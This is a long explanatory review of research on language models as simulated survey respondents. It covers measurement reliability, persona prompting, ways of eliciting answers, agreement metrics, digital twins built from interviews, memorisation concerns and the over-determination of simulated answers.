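# Language-model agents as survey respondents: reliability, question effects, social desirability and the measurement of depression

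## How surveys measure people and how a language model is made to answer one

A simulated respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey as a particular person. The researcher writes a description of that person, called the persona, places it above a survey question and records the model's answer. Researchers can repeat this with a few thousand personas that match a population and pool the answers into something that looks like a poll, a practice usually called silicon sampling. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real individual's data, so the researcher can compare its answers with that individual's, one by one. An agent also has a memory, such as an interview transcript or a record of its earlier answers.

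Researchers judge all of these against a human benchmark, the answers real people gave to the same questions. The comparison is difficult because the human answers are also measurements, with errors of their own. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* divides survey errors into those that come from whom a survey reaches and those that come from what it learns from them. The second kind matters most here, and psychologists have a simple model of it.

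### True scores, errors and hidden states

The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory* imagines a student who sits equivalent versions of one exam six times and scores 74, 78, 75, 81, 76 and 73. None of these is obviously the right number. Classical test theory writes each observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the score on the day, T is the true score and E is the error. T is the average the student would reach over endless independent repetitions, so the best guess from these six sittings is their mean, about 76. The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with T, so the variances add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E).

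Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. In this model it equals Var(T) / Var(X), the share of the variance in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. A lecture in Aalto University's *Statistical Research Methods D* (2021) likens it to a signal-to-noise ratio.

Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and the formula does not measure it. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every morning is perfectly reliable, but its T is three kilos above the person's weight. Davies (2013), in *Testing and Surveying*, notes that a very unreliable measure cannot be valid, but high reliability does not make a measure valid. This matters for language models because it is easy to set one up to repeat itself word for word.

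Depression shows why one question is often not enough. It is a latent state, which clinicians and researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from several signs. Poor sleep, for example, may come from depression or from caring for a newborn. A depression questionnaire therefore asks about sleep, appetite, mood, concentration and more, and adds up the answers. Suppose each of J questions reflects the same true score T plus an independent error E. The variance of the sum is then J² × Var(T) from the true score and only J × Var(E) from the errors, because independent errors partly cancel. If a single question has reliability r, the sum has reliability Jr / (1 + (J − 1)r). Nine questions with a reliability of only 0.4 each give a total with a reliability of about 0.86.

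The gain depends on people's answers to the questions being correlated. For example, depressed respondents must be more likely than others to report both poor sleep and low mood. If the answers are uncorrelated, the total score does not measure any single trait.

### How a person arrives at an answer

Survey researchers usually divide answering a question into four steps, an account associated with Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski's *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). The respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and picks one of the options. Roger Tourangeau had set out the steps earlier, in an essay in National Academies Press' *Background Papers*, using the example of someone asked whether they saw a doctor in the past two weeks. They may take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last one, or merge two similar visits into one memory.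 They may remember a visit clearly but misjudge its date, since emotionally striking events feel more recent. Even if they get all of this right, they may leave the visit out to avoid embarrassment.

When a survey asks for an opinion, there may be no fact to recall. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) starts from the finding that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Some researchers held that many people have no real attitude and pick almost at random, while others held that people have stable attitudes, which surveys measure noisily.

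Zaller and Feldman reject both accounts and argue that most people hold conflicting "considerations", reasons for leaning one way or the other. In their view, a question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance and with a tilt towards whatever the person has thought about recently, and the answer is the average of those. One teacher in their data emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The interviews offer some direct support. When interviewers asked people, before they answered, what the issue brought to mind, roughly three quarters showed some conflict, compared with 36% to 48% when the probe came after the answer. This fits the idea that an answer draws on only part of what a person thinks.

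T can still be defined as the average over all the handfuls a person might draw, but the meaning of E changes. Some of the "error" in an opinion survey is ambivalence, which is part of public opinion. A simulation that reproduces the average answer but not the scatter therefore misses part of public opinion.

### Choosing the people

A language model, by contrast, takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers then put most models through instruction tuning, further training that makes them follow instructions and favors approved answers. Rothschild, Brand and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research*, warned early that a model trained to avoid sensitive topics may be less likely to give an "anti-social" survey answer, which could skew results. Unlike a person, a simulated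 respondent also has no memory of a doctor's visit to draw on, so its answers have to come from its persona and the patterns in its training text.

Researchers first give the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 recorded facts about each: country, nine items on life circumstances such as age and household income, and 21 answers about personal values. Other researchers supply much more. The prompts in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) contain a Baltimore resident's profile and that resident's own answers from the 2025 round of the survey.

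Researchers can also simulate a survey without real respondents. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares personas that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up from its general knowledge with personas derived from film reviews and shopping histories or from survey answers. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filling in missing answers for people already on file from generating a whole population out of summary statistics. Generating a population is riskier because both the mix of people and their answers can be wrong.

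What a good result would prove also depends on what the persona contains. A question about voting is much easier to answer if the persona names the person's political party. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that if an interview transcript already contains the answer to a test question, the model is only looking it up.

### Writing the prompt

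The prompt joins the persona to the question. Zhao and colleagues use five parts: background on the survey, the respondent's profile, any further conditions, the task, and the format of the answer. A short invented example, on whether most people can be trusted:

> Answer the survey question below as this person would.
>
> Age: 52. Gender: female. Lives in: a small town. Main activity: paid work. Household income: coping.
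>
> "Most people can be trusted." Do you:
>
> A. Agree
>
> B. Neither agree nor disagree
>
> C. Disagree
>
> Reply with one letter only.

Prompts contain small choices that are easy to overlook, such as the role they give the model. Suchecki and Florès tell the model "You are role-playing as a consumer", although their questions concern trust, immigration and religion. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) casts the model as a political scientist who predicts what the person will say, rather than as the respondent.

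Converting a questionnaire to plain text also loses information. A person taking a survey on a screen sees only the questions that apply, in an order the software controls, whereas the model gets one long string. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) therefore treats the conversion as a translation task. Suchecki and Florès ran into this problem with the European Social Survey, which asks people whether children have ever lived in their household only if none live there now. "Not applicable" in the data therefore means that children do live there, but the prompt showed the label without that explanation for about a third of the personas.

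*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three formats for presenting survey questions to a model. Single-item presentation gives each question a fresh prompt, so nothing carries over from earlier questions. A battery puts all the questions in one prompt and asks for all the answers in one reply. Sequential presentation asks the questions one by one in a single conversation, so earlier answers stay in view.

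Kreutner and colleagues compared the formats on 7,530 participants in an American election study who had rated 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected about 10.8 million simulated ratings. The format hardly affected how well the models predicted individuals. With the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the average error was about 18 points in every format. The battery matched the spread of answers within groups about 8% more closely than single items did. It also took about an hour and a half of computing, compared with nearly three and a half hours for single items and nine and a half for the sequential format. They recommend the battery as a default but note that some small models did better with another format.

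That experiment leaves out the correlation between one person's answers, which a depression scale needs. If two women fit the persona above but only one is depressed, the depressed woman will tend to report bad sleep, low mood and poor concentration together in a real survey. If a model answers each question in a fresh prompt, nothing connects one simulated woman's sleep to her mood beyond the persona, which is identical for both women. Hou and Wang state more generally that separate generation can get the answers to each question right for a given profile and still set the covariance between questions within that profile to zero. Asking the questions in a battery or a running conversation makes the connection possible, but it also lets the question order and the model's own earlier answers influence later ones.

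### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get an answer from the model is to look at the probabilities it gives the answer options, without having it write a reply. Suppose that after the prompt above the model gives "A" a probability of 0.55, "B" 0.25 and "C" 0.10, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Rescaled to sum to one, that is 61% agree, 28% neither and 11% disagree. In practice, however, commercial services may reveal only the most probable tokens, and the model may be about to begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token reveals little about its choice.

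Alternatively, the researcher has the model pick an answer, usually with software that blocks any output except the listed options. The results then depend heavily on the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model picks the most probable option every time, so a hundred simulated women with this persona would all answer that people can be trusted. With ordinary sampling, about 61 of them would. In the earlier formula, temperature zero removes E, and with it the differences between people who share a profile.

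In one variant, the model states the percentages itself, for instance that 60% of such people would agree. Ahnert and colleagues call this a verbalised distribution.

With free text, the model answers in its own words and a later step maps the answer to the scale. Some see this method as a last resort, others as the most natural one. Ahnert and colleagues have the same model classify the answer. Suchecki and Florès describe another technique, called Semantic Similarity Rating, which converts the answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measures how close it is to a reference sentence for each point on the scale.

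Ahnert and colleagues tested eight such methods on ten open-weight models and four sets of political survey data from the United States and Germany, generating 32 million simulated answers. They scored individual predictions by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare options as heavily as common ones. Switching from first-token probabilities to a restricted choice raised the score by about 0.24 for the German vote of 2017 and 0.15 for the American vote of 2016, but made no detectable difference on seven questions about social and cultural change. Stated percentages did well at matching the distribution of answers within groups. Having the model reason at length before answering did not consistently help. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current ones. The more lasting lesson is that two teams with the same model,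 personas and questions can report quite different results because they read the answer differently.

### Measuring agreement

After collecting the simulated answers, the researcher needs a measure of how closely they match those of real respondents. Suppose 50% of real respondents agree that most people can be trusted, 20% choose the middle option and 30% disagree. Two simulations each put agreement at 70%, but simulation 1 has 20% choosing the middle option and 10% disagreeing, while simulation 2 has nobody choosing the middle option and 30% disagreeing.

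| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Mean absolute error | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 20% | 30% | | | | |
| Simulation 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 13.3 points | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| Simulation 2 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 13.3 points | 0.20 | 0.112 | 0.20 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average gap per option, here (20 + 0 + 20) / 3 = 13.3 percentage points.

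*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the gaps, written as proportions. Here it is (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the human shares p and the simulated shares q with their average m. It is half of Σ p log₂(p/m) plus half of Σ q log₂(q/m). For simulation 1, m is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The human sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) = 0.044, the simulated sum is 0.056, and the divergence is their average, 0.050. With base-2 logarithms, the result again lies between 0 and 1. Some researchers report its square root, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

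The *Wasserstein distance*, which Ahnert and colleagues use for ordered scales, also counts how far answers move along the scale. Simulation 1 moved 20% of people two steps, from disagree to agree, which gives a distance of 0.40, while Simulation 2 moved them only one step, which gives 0.20.

So the two simulations tie on two measures, and the other two rank them in opposite orders. Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises simulation 2 for an option that nobody picks, while the Wasserstein distance penalises simulation 1 for turning opponents into supporters. For a given total variation distance, mean absolute error falls as the number of options rises, so a distance of 0.20 means an error of 13.3 points on a three-option question but only 4 on a ten-option one. Mean absolute error can also mean the average miss per person on a numerical scale, as in the 18 points that Kreutner and colleagues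 found.

All of these can look good even when the model is wrong about particular groups, because errors in different groups cancel out. Morris and Leff (2026) write in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that the first test by their survey firm, Verasight, came within four percentage points for the whole population on familiar political questions, but that this result combined many errors within subgroups. Hou and Wang explain that simulating more respondents does not help, because it gives a more precise estimate of what the model would say without reducing the difference between the model's answers and people's.

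Interpreting a score also requires a lower and an upper benchmark. Ahnert and colleagues set the lower benchmark by shuffling the human answers at random. For individual predictions, their upper benchmark is a conventional statistical model trained on the human data, since no method can fully predict a person from a handful of facts. Another approach, called normalised accuracy, divides the language model's accuracy by the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again.

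### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what simulated answers are good for. Some hold that simulated respondents can stand in for people, at least for some questions and populations, because models have learned a great deal from their training text about how different groups answer. Companies that sell opinion research without interviews rely on some version of this view. Others hold that the answers do not measure people at all. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, the centre's vice president of methods and innovation, cites evidence that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. She also says that polling means asking real people, an objection that better models would not remove. A third group accepts simulated answers for limited jobs, or after correction with human data. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible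 AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, see serious risks to validity when simulated answers are used beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work and exploration. Statisticians who favour correction interview a modest number of people, measure how far the simulated answers miss, and adjust the estimate by that amount.

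## The case that simulated respondents can stand in for people

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using the prejudices that language models absorb from their training text, which most people consider a fault, as a research tool. They argued that because conservatives, liberals, churchgoers and atheists all wrote parts of that text, a model holds many biases rather than one, and a suitable persona should bring out the outlook of the matching group. They coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and circumstances in a model match those in real groups. Where fidelity is high, researchers can survey the model before they survey people, or when they cannot survey people at all.

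### Algorithmic fidelity

Asking a model without a persona would give a skewed result, because the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample. Argyle and colleagues separate this problem from the question of whether the model understands each group. Write V for a vote and B for the kind of person voting:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Suppose young people wrote 80% of the training text and 30% of them vote Republican, while older people wrote 20% and 55% of them do. The model's overall figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 55% = 35%. If only 40% of the electorate is young, the right figure is 45%. Silicon sampling corrects this by taking the mix of people, P(B), from a good survey and using the model only for how each kind of person votes, P(V | B). It does not correct errors in the model's P(V | B).

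"Out of One, Many" (Argyle et al., 2023) proposes four tests of fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona, and the relationships between answers should match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical thresholds; its standard is repeated support across surveys and groups.

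The researchers used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In the first study, it listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as real survey respondents had done. The researchers hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of the simulated ones, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

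The best-known result comes from using GPT-3 to simulate the presidential votes of real participants in the American National Election Studies. Each persona described one participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether they discussed politics. The 2012 and 2016 personas also included state and feelings about the flag. GPT-3 completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers counted the vote as Republican if the Republican candidate had the higher probability. The simulated vote matched the real one for 85% to 89% of people. The tetrachoric correlation between simulated and real votes, which estimates how strongly two yes-or-no variables are linked if each reflects an underlying scale, was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020.

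The persona names the person's party, so predicting that everyone votes for their own party would also work well. GPT-3 was right for 97% of strong partisans. For independents who lean to neither party, the correlation was 0.31, 0.41 and finally 0.02, and in 2020 GPT-3 predicted 53% of their votes correctly, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that these voters are the most conflicted and the least interested in politics, so anyone would struggle to predict their votes. That is fair, but these are also the voters a pollster has most to learn from asking.

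A third study went beyond voting. It had GPT-3 predict each of a participant's answers to twelve questions from the other eleven. The researchers then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The human and simulated values differed by 0.026 on average. On this test GPT-3 showed little sign of over-determination, the fault Suchecki and Florès describe, in which a persona predicts an answer far more strongly than the same facts do in real life.

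Results outside American politics are less consistent. Suchecki and Florès cite work on the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was -0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. The model evidently captures some national differences, but not enough to replace a survey of them. Suchecki and Florès also cite a review of 25 studies that found good fidelity for some outcomes and distortion for others.

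### Agents built from interviews

Argyle and colleagues claimed to match groups, not individuals. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to match individuals. They have since revised and retitled the paper, and the current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o.

An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It followed a script written for another project, which began with the person's life story and went on to work, health, money, race, politics and religion, and it made up its own follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality test, played five economic games with real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.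 Each interview transcript served as the persona for one agent.

On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, the interview agents gave the person's exact answer 69.4% of the time. Agents built from the person's other survey answers scored 69.3%, and agents with both sources scored 72.8%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Simulated respondents with only a demographic persona scored 60.4%, hardly more than the 59.3% that comes from giving everyone the sample's most common answer, so a demographic persona alone does little to predict individuals' answers.

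The interviews also made the agents more like particular people. Park and colleagues compared each simulated respondent with a generic one that had no information about anyone. Agents built from demographic information agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Agents built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

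Hou and Wang raise the concern about such transcripts in general that the model merely looks up answers. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that had a near-duplicate in the interview. The transcripts still contain the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, if a participant mentions studying full time, the model can infer that they have no supervisor at work. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview may be nearly as useful.

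The gains did not extend to games with money at stake, so people's accounts of their lives do not seem to reveal how much they will share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' predictions of participants' choices were off by 0.28 or 0.29 on average. The demographic version was off by 0.27, and predicting the sample average for everyone was off by 0.28. Participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21.

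Supporters have long expected better models to close such gaps. In July 2025, J. R. Anthis told Stanford (2025) that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. Park and colleagues provide a rough check. With the prompt held fixed, accuracy for 50 of their participants rose five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching about 70%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. The same people matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time, so two generations of models closed about a third of the gap.

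### Dividing by human inconsistency

The first version of the interview study became famous for a different number, a *normalised accuracy* of 85%. This is the raw score divided by the participants' retest score. The reasoning is that people change their answers, so a model shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers more closely than that person does when asked again.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* by putting 500 questions to 2,058 Americans over three waves. They held back the answers to a set of classic experiments and a pricing study, and built digital twins of the participants from the rest. A fourth wave repeated the held-back questions two weeks after the third. Yes-or-no questions score 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Other questions score one minus the gap between the answers divided by the width of the scale, so a 4 in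 place of a 5 on a five-point scale scores 0.75. On average the twins scored 71.72% and the participants' own repeat answers 81.72%, so the twins' normalised accuracy is 71.72 / 81.72, or about 88%.

This ratio makes the twins look closer to perfect than they are, because random guessing already scores 59.17% on the same questions, or 72% of the human retest score of 81.72%. Guessing scores this high because near misses earn partial credit. A fairer measure is how far the twins got from the guessing score towards the human retest score, which is 12.55 of 22.55 points, or 56%. The table applies the same arithmetic to both studies, but for Park and colleagues the baseline is the sample's most common answer.

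| | Raw accuracy | Divided by human retest | Distance covered from floor to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toubia and colleagues** | | | |
| Random guessing | 59.2% | 72% | 0% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% | 88% | 56% |
| Participants' retest | 81.7% | 100% | 100% |
| **Park and colleagues** | | | |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
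| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants' retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Supporters can object that this baseline is too high for the second study, because nobody knows the most common answers before running the survey. The most common answers from an older survey are a fair substitute. Those from the public 2022 round scored 56.3% on the 132 questions it shared with the study.

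Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%, because a model can match a person's answers more often than the person does on a retest. If someone is torn on a question and says yes 80% of the time, two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes for them will be right 80% of the time, because its prediction doesn't vary as a second answer would. Its normalised accuracy is therefore 0.80/0.68, or 118%.

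The same thing happens with correlations. In the X = T + E model, two sittings correlate at the reliability r, but an agent that knew T perfectly would correlate with one sitting at √r, which is larger. On ordered-scale questions, Park and colleagues found a retest correlation of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.64 between participants and agents with both interviews and survey answers. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 gives 0.84. Charles Spearman's standard correction instead divides 0.64 by the square root of the product of the participants' and agents' reliabilities. It gives 0.74, where a perfect agent would score 1. Supporters are therefore right that noise accounts for some of the shortfall, but dividing by the retest correlation overstates how much.

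Averaging can further distort normalised scores. On the personality test, the agents' profiles correlated 0.86 with participants' profiles, and participants' retest correlation was 0.95. The ratio of these is 0.91, but the reported normalised value is 1.00. This is probably because the ratio was calculated for each person before averaging, so a few people with erratic retests pulled the average up. The current version of the paper reports raw accuracy and retest figures side by side in the main text and normalised values in the supplement, which is a much better way to present them.

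### Predicting experiments

The twins in Toubia and colleagues' study reproduced six of ten effects that compare groups of people and that held up with the human participants. Among five effects that compare answers within a person, they reproduced two. In one experiment, about 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and protected against a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins did. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reports 19 more studies with such twins and describes five distortions.

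The strongest evidence that models can predict the results of experiments comes from *AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. *AI Forecasting* covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. Such an experiment might show one group a persuasive message and another group nothing, then compare their opinions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans in each condition and subtracted one simulated average from the other. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were as accurate as those of human forecasters or more so. *Nature* published the work in 2026, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author.

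Differences between conditions may be easier to simulate than levels of opinion. If a model makes everyone ten points too liberal, the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other. Correlation also doesn't penalize errors of scale. A model that predicted every effect at three times its true size would still score 1.0, and GPT-4 did systematically overestimate effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the agents with the richest personas also overstated the effects, by a median factor of 4.9, although their predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (r = 0.92, from only five points).

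A simulation can help a researcher choose which of twenty messages to test on people, but it is a poor guide to how many people to recruit. The sample size an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relies on a simulated effect twice the true size will recruit a quarter of the participants needed.

The economist Steve Bickley, who commented on the *Nature* paper, welcomed the results but warned that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. Supporters can accept this, since a pollster or an advertiser may want only the prediction.

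### Rating free text by similarity

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys that asked people how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. The surveys contained 9,300 human answers on a five-point scale. Most of the team work at PyMC Labs, and two work at Colgate-Palmolive. They argue that earlier attempts to simulate such answers failed because researchers asked models for a number. When the team asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always picked 3, the middle of the scale, while most people picked 4 or 5.

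Their alternative, Semantic Similarity Rating, compares the embedding of a free-text reply with those of five reference sentences, one for each point of the scale. Suppose the five similarities are 0.55, 0.60, 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.05, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.16, and rescaling these to sum to one gives 0%, 9%, 25%, 36% and 30%. Each simulated respondent thus contributes a spread of ratings rather than a single one. Without the subtraction, the five percentages would be almost equal, because even opposite statements about buying something have similar embeddings. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference sentences.

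With this method, GPT-4o's distributions came much closer to the human ones. Their similarity, measured as one minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, rose from 0.26 to 0.88. The ranking of products also improved, from 80% to 90% of the paper's measure of human test-retest reliability.

However, no one in this study took a survey twice. Maier and colleagues instead split the respondents to each survey into random halves 2,000 times and correlated the two sets of product averages. This measures how much the ranking depends on who happened to be in the sample, not whether people would repeat their answers. As with the retests above, both halves are noisy, so the estimated ceiling is lower than the true one.

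A bigger concern is that the researchers wrote and adjusted the reference sentences by hand for these same 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the sentences may work less well elsewhere. New sentences for a second question, about the product's relevance, gave 82%. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises the wider problem that researchers choose the model, the temperature, how much demographic detail to include and how to read the scale. It uses the third study by Argyle and colleagues as a test case.

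A model can match the distribution of human ratings and still rank the products poorly. When the team removed all demographic details from the persona, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human distributions even better, at 0.91, but its ranking of the products fell from 92% to 50% of the ceiling. Nearly every product had a human average close to 4, so a model that rated everything highly could match the distributions while giving the company almost no useful information. The full method still beat a conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys, which reached 65% on the ranking.

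### Memorised answers

Language models are trained on published surveys and papers, so a model that appears to predict a result may be recalling it. This is a problem for the older results, because the 2012 and 2016 election studies were public long before GPT-3 and the experiments in Toubia and colleagues are textbook material. Their twins used knowledge that their human counterparts lacked. One experiment tests whether a suggested number sways people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. It found no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

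Supporters' simplest reply is to test the model on events after its training text ends. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, and its predictions correlated more strongly with individual votes for 2020 than for 2012 or 2016. Its estimate of the overall result was less accurate for 2020, though. It put Trump's share at 47.2%, against 41.2% in the survey, an error of 6 points compared with 1.3 for 2012 and 4.5 for 2016. The 2020 personas also lacked two of the ten items, so the years are not directly comparable. And because most Americans voted for the same party in 2020 as in 2016, a model that had memorized 2016 voting patterns would do well anyway.

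Hewitt and colleagues have a stronger reply. Their collection includes studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, and the model's accuracy stayed high on those, which memory of the results cannot explain.

The interview agents could have recalled the typical American's answers from published results, but not a particular participant's, because the researchers have never released the interview transcripts. Someone who had memorised the 2022 survey would score about 56%, as noted above, while the interview agents scored 69.4%. Recall is also unlikely for the product surveys, which belonged to a company and were about products that did not exist yet.

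A model that hasn't seen the answers can still depend on its training text. Maier and colleagues attribute their success to the many online reviews and discussions of such products, and expect the method to fail where there is little such text. Most supporters would accept this, since the method is supposed to work by learning from what people have written. The disagreement is then about how well this learning extends to new issues, to countries where people write less online, and to opinions that have changed since training.

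*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that needs no interviews or individual training records and runs on a laptop. On questions held out from survey series it had trained on, its total variation distance from the real answers was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model using demographics and 0.056 for giving every group the national figure. It got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the statistical model, with half credit for predicting no difference. The national figure was already close to the real answers, so there was little room to improve.

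On new questions the ordering changed. The specialised system's distance was 0.047, while that of Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, was 0.033, or about three misplaced answers in a hundred. This result strongly supports the use of simulated respondents, but Anthropic does not publish Claude's training text, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it contained those surveys.

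## The case that simulated answers do not measure people

Even a simulation that misplaced only three answers in a hundred would not satisfy every critic. Some object on principle that a poll means asking people, so an accurate imitation of their answers is still not a poll. Others argue from evidence that language models do not answer as members of a population would. They say a model works more like an outsider guessing from a few cues, which causes errors that an overall average can hide.

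### The argument from principle

Pew Research Center has turned Courtney Kennedy's view that polling is "fundamentally about humans" into a rule. It does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

The argument has more force when it is about measurement than when it is only about the word "poll", because a company that wants a number can buy the same simulation under another name. Past weather records give a decent estimate of the temperature in Paris on any 5 December, but they give the same estimate during a cold snap. A thermometer registers the cold snap because the air acts on it. Interviews register changes of opinion in a similar way, because people who change their minds this week will give different answers. A model's answers stay the same until someone retrains it or puts the news into its prompt,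 and even then it can only infer how people reacted.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. An election forecast predicts something that officials will later count, he writes, and nobody needs to talk to voters to make one. The share of voters who would choose a candidate today is a much fuzzier quantity. Anyone can check a simulated election result against the ballots, but the only way to check simulated answers to a question such as whether immigrants improve a country is to ask people. If simulations replaced interviews altogether, nobody would notice when the simulated answers began to drift from what people would say.

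Ordinary polls also depend on modelling, as supporters can point out, because pollsters weight their samples and guess who will vote, but pollsters are adjusting answers that people actually gave.

### Over-determination

Suchecki and Florès asked what kind of process produces a simulated answer. If the model behaves like a random member of the public who fits the persona, the facts in the persona should predict its answers about as well as they predict real people's answers. If the model instead estimates what such a person would typically say, those facts should predict its answers much better.

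To find out, Suchecki and Florès used the 14,000 Europeans described earlier, each with a persona of 31 facts. They compared each person's answers to 15 attitude questions with those Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini gave for that person. The questions covered trust, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. They then used regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts, separately for the people and for each model, and scored the predictions on respondents they had left out of the fitting.

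The facts predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, 70% of the variance in Gemini's and 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the models' answers varied less than people's to begin with. Suchecki and Florès therefore also express everything in units of the human variance:

explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(human answers)

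R² is the share of variance that the facts predict.

| Share of the variance in people's answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this gap over-determination. On the question of whether children should learn obedience, the variance due to the persona alone in each model's answers was 1.2 times the total variance in people's answers.

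One objection is that human answers include random error, which no set of facts could predict. Suchecki and Florès checked this by assuming that the reliability of the human answers was as low as 0.5, and the gap remained. If half of the human variance were error, the persona would explain 0.192 / 0.5, or 38%, of the remaining variance, still far below 70%.

Asking the model repeatedly does not restore the missing variation either. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 of the personas, and the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the personas do not explain.

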